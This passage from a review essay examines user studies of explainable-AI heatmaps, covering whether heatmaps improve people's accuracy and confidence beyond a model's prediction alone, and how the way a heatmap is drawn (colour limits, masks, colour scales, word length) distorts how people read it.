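Explanations can also make people less confident when the AI is wrong. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested this with 31 medical geneticists, who diagnosed genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces. They diagnosed each photograph alone and then with the AI's help. Eighteen of the geneticists saw only the AI's probabilities for each syndrome. The other 13 also saw a heatmap and scores for the importance of the eyes,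 nose and mouth.

| Change in confidence, on a scale from −2 to +2 | Prediction only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| AI wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

Confidence rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and both changes were larger with heatmaps, as one would hope with a good explanation. But Sümer and colleagues report no significance test for these differences, and with 13 people in one group, the differences could easily be due to chance.

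The fall in confidence was also far too small. When the AI was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy dropped by about 21 points in both groups, but their confidence fell by only 0.154, about 4% of the length of its scale. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the geneticists clearly did not notice how much the AI's mistakes had lowered their accuracy.

The table sorts the answers by whether the AI was right. A fall in confidence when the AI is wrong is not always desirable, because a geneticist who rejects the wrong prediction and gives the correct diagnosis should be confident. To measure discrimination, researchers would have to sort the answers by whether the geneticist was right. In the study by Shitole and colleagues, students who used structured attention graphs did show discrimination, since they were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

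### When higher confidence is a benefit

Higher confidence is useful when people were underconfident, or when their accuracy has risen at least as much. A doctor who recognises nearly every benign mole but is only 60% sure each time may send many healthy patients for biopsies. If an explanation gives her good reason to trust her judgment, she can avoid those biopsies even if her accuracy stays the same.

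How much confidence matters depends on what people do with it. Suppose the participant in the worked example asks for a second opinion whenever she is less than 75% sure. Before she sees the AI's answer, she is 70% sure of each of her own answers, so she asks about all 12 images and a colleague can catch all four of her mistakes. Afterwards she is 80% sure of each answer and never asks, so nobody catches her mistakes, though she makes only three. In the alternative version, where she is 88% sure when right and 56% sure when wrong, she asks about only the three images she got wrong.

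Confident people are also harder to correct. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, when a student's first answer differed from the AI's, students who had been least confident switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Confident students are therefore more likely to keep their first answer, whether it is right or wrong. A misleading explanation that raises a person's confidence may also make them slower to accept a colleague's correction, though the experiment did not test this.

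An explanation can also help without changing average confidence. If it makes people surer of their right answers and less sure of their wrong ones, the two changes can cancel out. A study that reported only the average would then miss the improvement.

Explanations sometimes improve decisions enough to justify a large rise in confidence. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5%. The study did not measure confidence, but the students who saw explanations would have had good reason to be more confident than the others.

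### Why some participants should simply answer twice

In most of these studies, people rated their confidence, were shown something new and rated it again. Their confidence may rise because they have looked at the image for longer, or because an answer feels more settled once they have given it, rather than because of what they were shown. It may also fall if they notice something they missed the first time.

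To separate these effects from those of the AI, a study needs a control group that answers twice without seeing anything new. The usual prediction-only group should also answer twice. Suppose average confidence starts at 70% in all three groups, then rises to 74% among people who just answer again, 76% among those who see the prediction, and 80% among those who see the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction adds two points to the control group's rise, and the heatmap adds another four. A study with only the third group would report a ten-point rise and might attribute all of it to the heatmap.

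A control group matters most when a rise in confidence is small. In the study by Xu and colleagues, every participant saw the AI's answer, so a second look alone could explain the 1.5% rise in lay people's confidence. People in the AI-first order answered again without help, but only after seeing the AI's answer. The prediction-only group can still serve as a control for the explanations if researchers directly test the differences between interfaces.

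Chanda and colleagues showed all the clinicians the explanations in the last phase, so they can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of repetition. The puzzle study has the same problem at its third stage. Confidence did not rise when the students answered for the second time, but the AI often contradicted them at that point, which could have cancelled out a rise due to repetition.

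Researchers can rule out the effect of a second look by comparing separate groups of people who each answer only once. Lutton (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Dermatology* that randomly assigned people to identify skin conditions with a web search, with an AI tool, or with a similar-looking tool that relied on panels of dermatologists. People with the AI tool were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who searched the web, and they were also more confident. But they were still wrong more than three-quarters of the time, so their higher confidence was justified only if it was still fairly low.

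The prediction-only group in the facial-phenotyping study was a suitable control for the heatmaps because it also answered twice. When the AI was right, confidence rose by 0.11 points more with heatmaps than without them. Answering twice is unlikely to explain this difference, but a larger study would be needed to rule out chance.

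## Whether heatmaps help people classify better than the prediction alone

A heatmap usually appears with the model's prediction, so studies need to measure how much it helps beyond the prediction alone. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, for example, clinicians' accuracy rose by 6.1 percentage points with the prediction and by only 0.9 more with the explanation.

### A heatmap without the model's answer

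Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing a heatmap before the prediction. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 94 student and qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality, first without help, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its probability.

| Examinations | Without help | With heatmap | With AI's diagnosis |
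|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap made almost no difference overall. Of all answers, the share that were correct fell slightly, from 52.7% to 51.6%. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the heatmap (p = 0.015).

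The later rise of about eight points may not be entirely due to the AI's diagnosis. In the first two stages, participants judged each image separately, but in the last they judged the whole examination, which had at least two images. A fracture can be visible from one angle and hidden from another, so seeing all the images together may have helped. Participants also judged the whole examination before they saw the AI's diagnosis, but Rainey and colleagues left those answers out of their analysis. Including them would have helped separate the two effects.

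The AI was also right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so its heatmaps may often have highlighted the wrong place. But even when the AI was right, the heatmap did not raise accuracy.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake reviews. Explanations shown without the model's label helped slightly, while the label itself helped much more. Highlighted words also increased people's trust in the model's predictions, even when the words were chosen at random.

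### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured what a heatmap adds to a prediction. They showed 320 lay people photographs with a network's label and its probability, and asked whether each label was right. Half the participants saw photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects, and the other half saw photographs of 120 dog breeds.

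Each participant used one interface for 30 photographs. Some saw only the label and probability, while others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted category. The heatmap methods included Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's score for the label. As a control, a separate program marked the most prominent object without using the classifier.

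| Shown with the label and probability | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made little difference in either task. The margin of error was about four points on ImageNet and five on the dogs, so the study can't rule out a modest gain or loss. The map of the prominent object did about as well as Grad-CAM, so there is no sign that people benefited from what Grad-CAM showed about the classifier.

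On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs did best. They did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the map of the prominent object, but the paper does not report a significant advantage over the prediction alone. On the dog images, people shown similar photographs or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those shown the prediction alone.

Before every question, all participants, including the prediction-only group, read a short definition of the predicted category and saw three photographs from it. The researchers chose these photographs at random from those the network had classified correctly with a probability of at least 90%. The study therefore tests whether similar examples help more than random ones, and it may underestimate how much examples help people who would otherwise see none.

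Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet photographs. The six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Grad-CAM was not obviously useful even to these researchers, who had experience with heatmaps, but the groups were tiny and nobody was tested with the prediction alone.

### Why similar photographs helped in one task and hurt in the other

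The network labelled a bee-eater in one ImageNet photograph as a lorikeet. The lorikeets in the similar photographs had a distinctive blue and orange pattern that this bird lacked, so a person could see that the label was wrong without knowing what a bee-eater was.

This kind of comparison is harder with dogs. When the network confuses a Gordon setter with a Bernese mountain dog, the similar photographs show another large black and tan dog, and a lay person may take the resemblance as evidence that the label is right. Heatmaps often colour a broad region of the dog's body without showing which feature distinguishes the breed.

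The figures for unaltered photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' appendix fit this account. A helpful heatmap should lead people both to accept a larger share of correct labels and to reject a larger share of wrong ones.

| Shown with the label and probability | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
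| Nothing else | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Most prominent object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs improved both figures. On the dog images, they made people more likely to accept both right and wrong labels, and accuracy fell about twice as much on wrong labels as it rose on right ones. Grad-CAM also made people slightly more likely to accept both right and wrong labels in each task.

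Participants did hardly any better on dog breeds they said they already knew, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the poor results with dogs. With the prediction alone, accuracy was 61.9% for familiar breeds and 61.6% for unfamiliar ones. Knowing roughly what a Gordon setter looks like may not be enough to tell it from a similar breed.

The choice of test photographs also affected the results, because the network's label was right for only a third of them. Another third were ordinary photographs that the network had misclassified, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group averaged on the dogs. An interface that encourages people to agree with the network will do badly in such a test, even if it would help with a network that is usually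 right.

### Results with a more realistic share of errors

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy for a more typical mix of unaltered photographs. They sorted the photographs into easy, medium and hard. Easy photographs were those the network classified correctly with a high probability or incorrectly with a low one. Hard photographs were those it classified correctly with a low probability or incorrectly with a high one, and medium photographs had probabilities between 40% and 60%. They then weighted people's accuracy in each group by how common such photographs are.

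For the dogs, showing people similar photographs gave the highest weighted accuracy, an estimated 82.9%. Easy photographs with a correct label make up 70.9% of the weighted total. People accepted 97.5% of these labels when they saw similar photographs, compared with 86.7% when they saw only the prediction. That difference adds almost eight points to overall accuracy, which more than offsets the extra mistakes people made on wrong labels.

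Heatmaps also looked better on ImageNet after weighting. Estimated accuracy was 84.8% with the prediction alone and 88.8% with Grad-CAM, the best heatmap. This is the study's strongest evidence that a heatmap can help people more than the prediction alone, but it depends on very few decisions. Most of the four-point gain comes from easy photographs with correct labels, where the published percentages imply that people wrongly rejected 8 of 103 labels with the prediction alone and 2 of 101 with Grad-CAM. If Grad-CAM had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

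The paper also compares people's accuracy with that of a simple automatic rule, which accepts a label if its probability is above a fixed threshold. It reports that the rule is 80.8% accurate on ImageNet and 81.1% on the dogs. By these figures, people shown only the prediction beat the rule by four percentage points on ImageNet, and people shown similar photographs beat it by almost two on the dogs.

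However, these comparisons use different sets of photographs. The rule's figures include photographs with probabilities of 30–40% and 60–80%, which the human estimates leave out. On the rest, the rule is by definition right about all the easy photographs and wrong about all the hard ones, and the published figures imply that it is right about just over half of the medium ones. This gives it an accuracy of about 85% in both tasks. On ImageNet, that is level with people who had only the prediction, and on the dogs it is higher than every group's accuracy. It is therefore uncertain whether people and the network together did better than the rule alone on ImageNet, and they probably did not on the dogs.

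### Heatmaps for predicting a network's answers

A heatmap might help people understand a classifier even if it doesn't improve their own classifications. In the cat-and-horse task from *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations*, 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted a network's answers for 14 new photographs. They all studied examples first, and half of them saw heatmaps of those examples, but nobody saw heatmaps of the new photographs.

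People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). This difference is less than one extra correct answer out of 14, and it could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 11 percentage points. Participants' confidence did not change significantly.

The heatmaps changed what people noticed much more than how well they predicted. When asked what the network responded to, people with heatmaps mostly named parts of the animal or things attached to it, such as legs or a saddle. These made up 84% of the features they mentioned, compared with 55% for people without heatmaps. The rest were general properties such as colour, lighting or background. Heatmaps can't easily show these, so people who use heatmaps may overlook them.

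Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, their predictions were right for 79% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, 47% of those in which it detected an animal that was not there, and 37% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be right on 67% of the photographs, but it was right on only 43%. Heatmaps did not make the network predictable, and the study did not test whether they reduced participants' overestimation of its accuracy.

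### An ideal heatmap

A heatmap may fail to help because the method highlighted the wrong places or because people have trouble using any heatmap. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by including an ideal heatmap, which they designed by hand so that most images with the same right answer had the same pattern of colour. People who worked out the pattern could answer most of the questions correctly.

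The participants had experience with machine learning and did two tasks. In the first, they compared two models for detecting trains and buses, one of which had learned from mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks. For each new photograph, they had to choose the model more likely to classify it correctly. In the second, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer. Some participants saw heatmaps only while they studied 32 examples, and others also saw them during the test.

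| Heatmap | Choosing a model: examples only | Choosing a model: examples and test | Effect of blurring: examples only | Effect of blurring: examples and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Ideal | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

People without heatmaps scored 67.8% when choosing a model and 56.9% when predicting the effect of blurring. None of the heatmaps produced a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The largest change was a 19-point drop for people who saw SmoothGrad during the test, which narrowly missed the corrected threshold.

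These results are too imprecise to rule out that the ideal heatmap helped. The published margins of error imply that each group had only five to seven people, and they treat all of a person's answers as independent. Even on that generous assumption, the ideal heatmap's effect on choosing a model when it was visible in the test could be anything from a five-point loss to a 21-point gain. The more informative result is that people interpreted the heatmap in very different ways even though it followed simple rules, a problem that a better algorithm would not solve.

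Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models. With the ideal heatmap, 42% mentioned how the models treated cars and other vehicles, compared with 17% of people without heatmaps. But in the blurring task, heatmaps may have distracted people from a simple pattern: if the model had not detected a train or bus in the original photograph, blurring did not change its answer. About five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. The groups are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

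### Adding heatmaps to other explanations

In the skin-disease study by Furby and colleagues, all 12 doctors had adjustable concepts, and six of them also had heatmaps. The doctors with heatmaps diagnosed 81.7% of their images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the others.

The difference is four more right answers out of 60. The reported p-value of 0.09 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for an improvement; a two-tailed test would give about 0.18. Judging from the published figures, the true effect could range from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of 17. Doctors with heatmaps agreed with the model about as often as those without (80.0% and 81.7%), so if the gain is real, it probably did not come from copying the model more often. The experiment had no unaided or prediction-only group, so it can't show how much the doctors gained from the prediction itself.

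Furby and colleagues included a prediction-only group in a second experiment, in which 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that read photographs of the cards. Players made the recommended move 74.4% of the time in their first game, without the model. In later games, those who saw only an accurate model's advice averaged 84.6%, and those who also saw named concepts averaged 91.0%. Practice may explain part of the rise after the first game.

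The results for heatmaps were mixed. With the accurate model, players with both heatmaps and adjustable concepts averaged 83.4%. Those with adjustable concepts alone averaged 83.8% if they adjusted them and 86.6% if they did not. With a less accurate model, players with heatmaps did better than those without. Each version of the interface had about 13 players. Players could read the cards themselves, so they could learn little from a heatmap about what was in the picture.

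### Network accuracy is not radiologists' accuracy

Some medical AI papers report high accuracy alongside heatmaps, but that accuracy doesn't show whether the heatmaps helped doctors. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) claim that adding explainable AI and feedback from radiologists improved their system. The accuracies they report include 96.7% for one network on its training images and 99.9% for a different network on test images. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the heatmaps' effect on radiologists.

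A study could measure whether heatmaps help radiologists more than the prediction alone by showing each radiologist the prediction for every scan but a heatmap for only half of them, then swapping the halves for the next radiologist. No radiologist would see the same scan twice, so a second look could not explain any improvement.

### Which users and tasks might benefit

The evidence for heatmaps is better for examining a model than for classifying images. In the study by Colin and colleagues, heatmaps helped people predict the answers of the biased husky-and-wolf classifier, where the snowy background was easy to see once the heatmap highlighted it. They helped slightly in the cat-and-horse study, where the network had no such obvious flaw. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on the background therefore has good reason to look at heatmaps.

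Heatmaps may help lay people classify everyday objects slightly better than the prediction alone, but this has not been established. When users can't tell the categories apart, as with dog breeds, heatmaps give them little basis for rejecting a wrong label. Doctors might use heatmaps better because they know more about medical images than lay people know about dogs, but the study by Furby and colleagues is too small to confirm this.

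Most of these studies are also too small to rule out a useful gain. An improvement of two percentage points could matter to a hospital that reads thousands of scans a week. If people are right 75% of the time with the prediction alone, a study would need about 7,350 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, according to the sample-size formula for independent decisions. Nguyen and colleagues collected about 1,000 per group, and Furby and colleagues collected 60 from each group of doctors.

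### From the laboratory to practice

Laboratory studies also differ from practice in ways that could make heatmaps look better or worse than they are. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, 43% of participants used a mobile phone and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. Each person was assigned three examinations, which left little time to learn when to follow the AI's heatmaps. A radiographer who used the same system for months might learn to read its heatmaps or stop looking at them.

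Participants in most of these studies also had to choose an answer from the image alone, whereas a doctor can examine the patient, compare earlier scans or order another test. A heatmap that would change a doctor's answer in an experiment may make no difference in practice if she was going to order another test anyway. It could also help in ways the experiments don't measure, for instance by quickly showing her that the AI responded to a bandage, so she can ignore its answer.

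Much of the research does not reach the people who would use the heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues found that only 12 of the 51 studies in their review of medical imaging appeared in journals read mainly by practising clinicians. They also excluded 90 papers from the review because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations.

A hospital that already uses an AI system could test the heatmap's effect by showing the prediction for every patient but the heatmap for only a random half. It could then compare correct diagnoses, further tests and treatment between the two halves.

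## How the drawing of a heatmap affects ratings and readings

A hospital that ran such a trial would be testing one particular drawing of the heatmap. A heatmap method produces a grid of numbers, which software turns into a picture. Different settings can produce very different pictures from the same numbers. When students in the *ShapBPT* study praised the crisp regions in its heatmaps, they may have been rating the drawing as much as the method.

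### From numbers to colours

Raw importance values can be any size, so software usually scales them before drawing the heatmap. It often subtracts the lowest value in the image from each value and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The results run from 0 to 1, and the strongest cell in every image gets a 1, however weak it was. If every raw value for a second photograph were a tenth as large, its heatmap would look the same, so users couldn't tell from the colours that its values were weaker.

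The next step is clipping, which sets a lower limit $p_0$ and an upper limit $p_1$. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe a rule that can be written as

$$c = \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{t - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the scaled value and $c$ is the strength of the colour. Values below $p_0$ get no colour, values above $p_1$ get full colour, and values in between get partial colour. The table shows two pairs of limits applied to a strip of seven cells across a photograph.

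| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 2 | 4 | 8 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Scaled to 0–1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Colour with limits 0.4 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour with limits 0 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

With the first pair of limits, the picture shows one bright cell with a faint neighbour. With the second, five of the seven cells are coloured, three of them at full colour. A user who sees the first picture might conclude that the model relied on a single spot, while a user who sees the second might conclude that it relied on most of the strip. If users complain that a heatmap is too diffuse or leaves out part of the object, the limits may be the cause.

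Other settings matter too. Smoothing blends neighbouring cells, so a few coarse blocks look like a smooth patch. The colour scale maps values to colours, and an abrupt change of colour can make a small difference in value look like a boundary. An overlay with too little transparency can hide the mark in the photograph that a dermatologist needs to examine. An outline around all values above a threshold gives the region a sharp edge but hides the differences inside it.

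### Judging whether a heatmap fits an object

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of such choices on 90 people, most of whom had little or no known background in AI. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with one object outlined, and nine drawings of the same Grad-CAM values with different limits or thresholds. They selected all the drawings they thought captured the object well, or none. The researchers told them to consider whether the highlighted area covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts.

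Thirty people saw masks, which show only the parts of the photograph whose importance is above a threshold. Another 30 saw contours, which are coloured lines joining points of equal importance. The rest saw a continuous colour scale. The researchers deliberately chose Grad-CAM maps that fitted the object badly. A third of the maps covered too much, a third covered too little, and a third only partly overlapped the object.

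When a map covered too much, people accepted an average of 4.24 of the nine drawings with contours, 3.90 with the colour scale and 2.63 with masks. The type of drawing had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how much a better fit increased acceptance. Zhao and colleagues measured fit by intersection over union, the area shared by the object and the highlighted region divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For each 0.1 increase in this measure, people accepted about 0.85 more drawings with contours, 0.80 more with the colour scale and 0.44 more with masks. The difference between contours and the colour scale was not significant.

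One photograph of a polar bear shows why masks may do worse. A participant who saw the colour scale accepted six of the nine drawings, while one who saw masks accepted three. In the colour version, a faint area joined the bright patches on the upper and lower body, but the masks left a gap between them. Graded colour also lets people ignore a weak patch on the background, which a mask shows as clearly as the strongest part of the map.

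However, the numbers of accepted drawings are not entirely comparable, because masks and contours each had one setting that varied, while the colour scale had two. The nine colour drawings therefore did not vary in the same way as the nine masks, which may explain part of the gap.

People also tolerated colour on the background more than gaps on the object. Across all types of drawing, they accepted 3.59 drawings when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. This preference could work against faithful heatmaps. If a network recognises a goldfinch from its head alone, a faithful heatmap colours only the head, but people may prefer one that colours the whole bird and some of the background around it.

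The best settings also depended on the map. People preferred higher thresholds, which shrink the visible region, for maps that covered too much. A researcher who chose the threshold separately for each method could therefore raise a method's ratings without improving the values it computes. The study covered only Grad-CAM, so the size of these effects may differ for methods that produce finer detail.

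### Long words look more important

Participants in the Grad-CAM experiment judged whether a picture fitted an object. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked the more basic question of whether people can read an importance value off a heatmap.

In one study, 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with every word shaded between white and red. They believed that the colours came from a model that judged whether a review was positive or negative. For one word in each sentence, they answered the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word … was to the model?" The colours were in fact random. Long words were no redder than short ones on average, so any difference in their ratings had to come from how people read the display.

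The researchers then estimated the separate effect of each feature. In simplified form, their model was

$$r_{ij} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + \dots + u_i + v_j$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the tendency of person $i$ to give a high rating to the word in sentence $j$. Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. As in the mixed model for accuracy, $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow for differences between people and between sentences.

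Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly read the heatmaps as intended. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. The rise may be due to the coloured box, which was wider for longer words. Schuff and colleagues had no firm explanation for the fall.

Ratings also depended on what people thought of the word itself. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colours alone would predict, which suggests that participants mixed up what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important, even though its colour showed that it was important to the model.

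Two further experiments tested whether the results depended on the language or on the random colours. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking. In the other, 60 people saw English reviews with real importance values from integrated gradients. Word length had a significant effect on ratings in both. In German, which has longer words, ratings levelled off at about 15 letters instead of falling after eight letters.

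Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found the effect again in longer texts from Wikipedia, using both random values and values from SHAP, another method for scoring words. They also found that a word's rating depends on the colours of the words next to it, so a reader may rate two words of the same colour differently. Neighbours on the left and right have different effects.

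Something similar could happen with images, because LIME's patches vary in size and a large patch puts more colour on the screen than a small one with the same weight. The text experiments make this plausible, but they did not test images.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

The experiment with integrated gradients also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary heatmaps, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts. The correction uses the fitted curves to predict when people will overestimate or underestimate a word's importance, then adjusts the word's colour to compensate.

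The bar charts removed the effect of word length, probably because a bar's height does not depend on how many letters the word has. In the first experiment, people's ratings had drifted upwards over the 150 sentences, and the corrected colours reduced this drift.

Both remedies have drawbacks. Corrected colours no longer correspond directly to the method's values, and a correction based on average readers can be wrong for a particular reader. Bar charts may be less popular. In the later restaurant-review study, people felt less able to predict the program's behaviour with bar charts than with heatmaps.

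### Colour scales and visual impairment

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined colour scales as part of work on CUE, a model of how people understand explanations. According to CUE, people first perceive an explanation's visual features, then make sense of them, and finally draw conclusions about the AI. If so, a poor colour scale could make both later stages harder.

In one study, 455 crowdworkers judged whether an AI had classified images correctly. Each person saw 16 images with heatmaps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the model's score back through its layers to the pixels). The heatmaps used three colour scales: BWR, which runs from blue through white to red; Coolwarm, a softer blue-to-red scale; and Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency. After each judgment, participants rated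 their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could use the explanation.

Participants' accuracy averaged 51.4%, barely better than guessing, but their confidence averaged 73%. If they treated the confidence scale as a probability, they were overconfident by about 22 percentage points. The other published figures suggest that they accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, much like the participants who saw Grad-CAM in HIVE.

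The paper concludes that colour scales affect people's experience but not their accuracy. Its published tests don't establish this, because they don't compare one colour scale with another. For each scale, they compare the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment with the other 377, and the table shows the size of the gap between these two groups.

| Colour scale | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
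|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Each number compares two people picked at random, one from each group. It is the chance that the person without an impairment reports the better experience, minus the chance that the other person does. If there are no ties, a value of 0.30 means the chances are 65% and 35%.

People with visual impairments had a worse experience with all three scales, and the gap was larger with Cividis than with BWR. This is surprising because 55 of these 78 people reported colour blindness, which Cividis is meant to help with. However, the p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are much too large for gaps of this size among 455 people, and would fit a sample of roughly 110 with the same share of impaired participants. If fewer people saw those two scales, the larger gaps may partly reflect who saw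 them.

Participants were already close to guessing, so a bad colour scale could hardly have lowered their accuracy. The lack of a difference in accuracy is therefore little evidence that the choice of scale is harmless. A test of colour scales needs a task that people can do reasonably well with at least one of them.

### Hard edges or graded colour

In a small study reported in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) asked people which drawing they preferred. They built a model that answers questions about scanned documents. The model first produces a heatmap of the parts of the page relevant to the question. It then marks a region that it predicts will contain the answer and reads the answer from that region alone.

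Seventeen unpaid volunteers, mostly students, compared two ways of drawing the heatmap. Ten preferred graded colour, four preferred a hard-edged mask and three had no preference. Those who chose graded colour said it gave a better overview and looked less noisy. For marking the answer region, 11 people preferred a rectangle, partly because it hid less of the document, and five preferred a mask that darkened the rest of the page.

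Both results are uncertain. If people had no preference between the two heatmaps, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time.

The published scores for how misleading the heatmaps seemed are even harder to interpret. Hard edges scored 6.25 out of 7 and graded colour scored 4.3. An average of 6.25 is impossible with 17 whole-number ratings but possible with four. The scores and their spread are consistent with the 6.25 coming from the four people who preferred hard edges and the 4.3 from the ten who preferred graded colour. Indrehus and colleagues do not give the wording of the question. People would be unlikely to prefer a drawing they found highly misleading, so they may have been rating the version they rejected. The scores therefore can't show which drawing seemed more misleading.

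### Comparing methods fairly

Suppose methods A and B get average ratings of 4.0 and 4.1 with soft edges, and 5.0 and 5.1 with crisp ones. A study that showed A with soft edges and B with crisp edges would find an advantage of 1.1 points for B, but only 0.1 of this would come from the method. Researchers couldn't tell this from the ratings alone. To attribute a difference in ratings to the method, they would have to keep the drawing the same or vary it on purpose.

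Heatmaps from different methods are hard to draw in the same way. The same colour limits can colour a small spot for a method whose values are concentrated and half the photograph for one whose values are more even. Researchers can instead highlight an equal share of each photograph, as in the Dresden experiments, where every method revealed 5%, but this removes the graded colour that people in the Grad-CAM experiment seemed to use.

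In a better design, researchers draw each method's heatmaps in several styles. If B beats A with soft edges, crisp edges and outlines, the reason is probably the values B produces. If B wins only with crisp edges, the researchers should report that limit. They can also draw random values in the same style to see how much of the rating comes from style alone. Style is unlikely to account for the whole rating, since few participants in the study by Plummer and colleagues found random heatmaps helpful.

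### When the drawing should count

One reply is that a study should test the drawing too, because users never see the numbers without one. This is fair when the question is which finished interface to use. A hospital choosing between two products needs to know how its doctors respond to the screens they will see. If one product is better only because of its colours, the hospital still benefits from choosing it.

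A paper's claim that a new method finds the important regions better than an old one may not hold if the advantage came from how the heatmaps were drawn. Other people will use the method with their own software and colours, and the advantage may then disappear. The older method might also catch up if its heatmaps were redrawn, which would be much less work than replacing it.

Even a hospital that cares only about the finished product should check whether people read it correctly, because doctors could prefer a coloured report to a bar chart and still overestimate the importance of the report's longer words.
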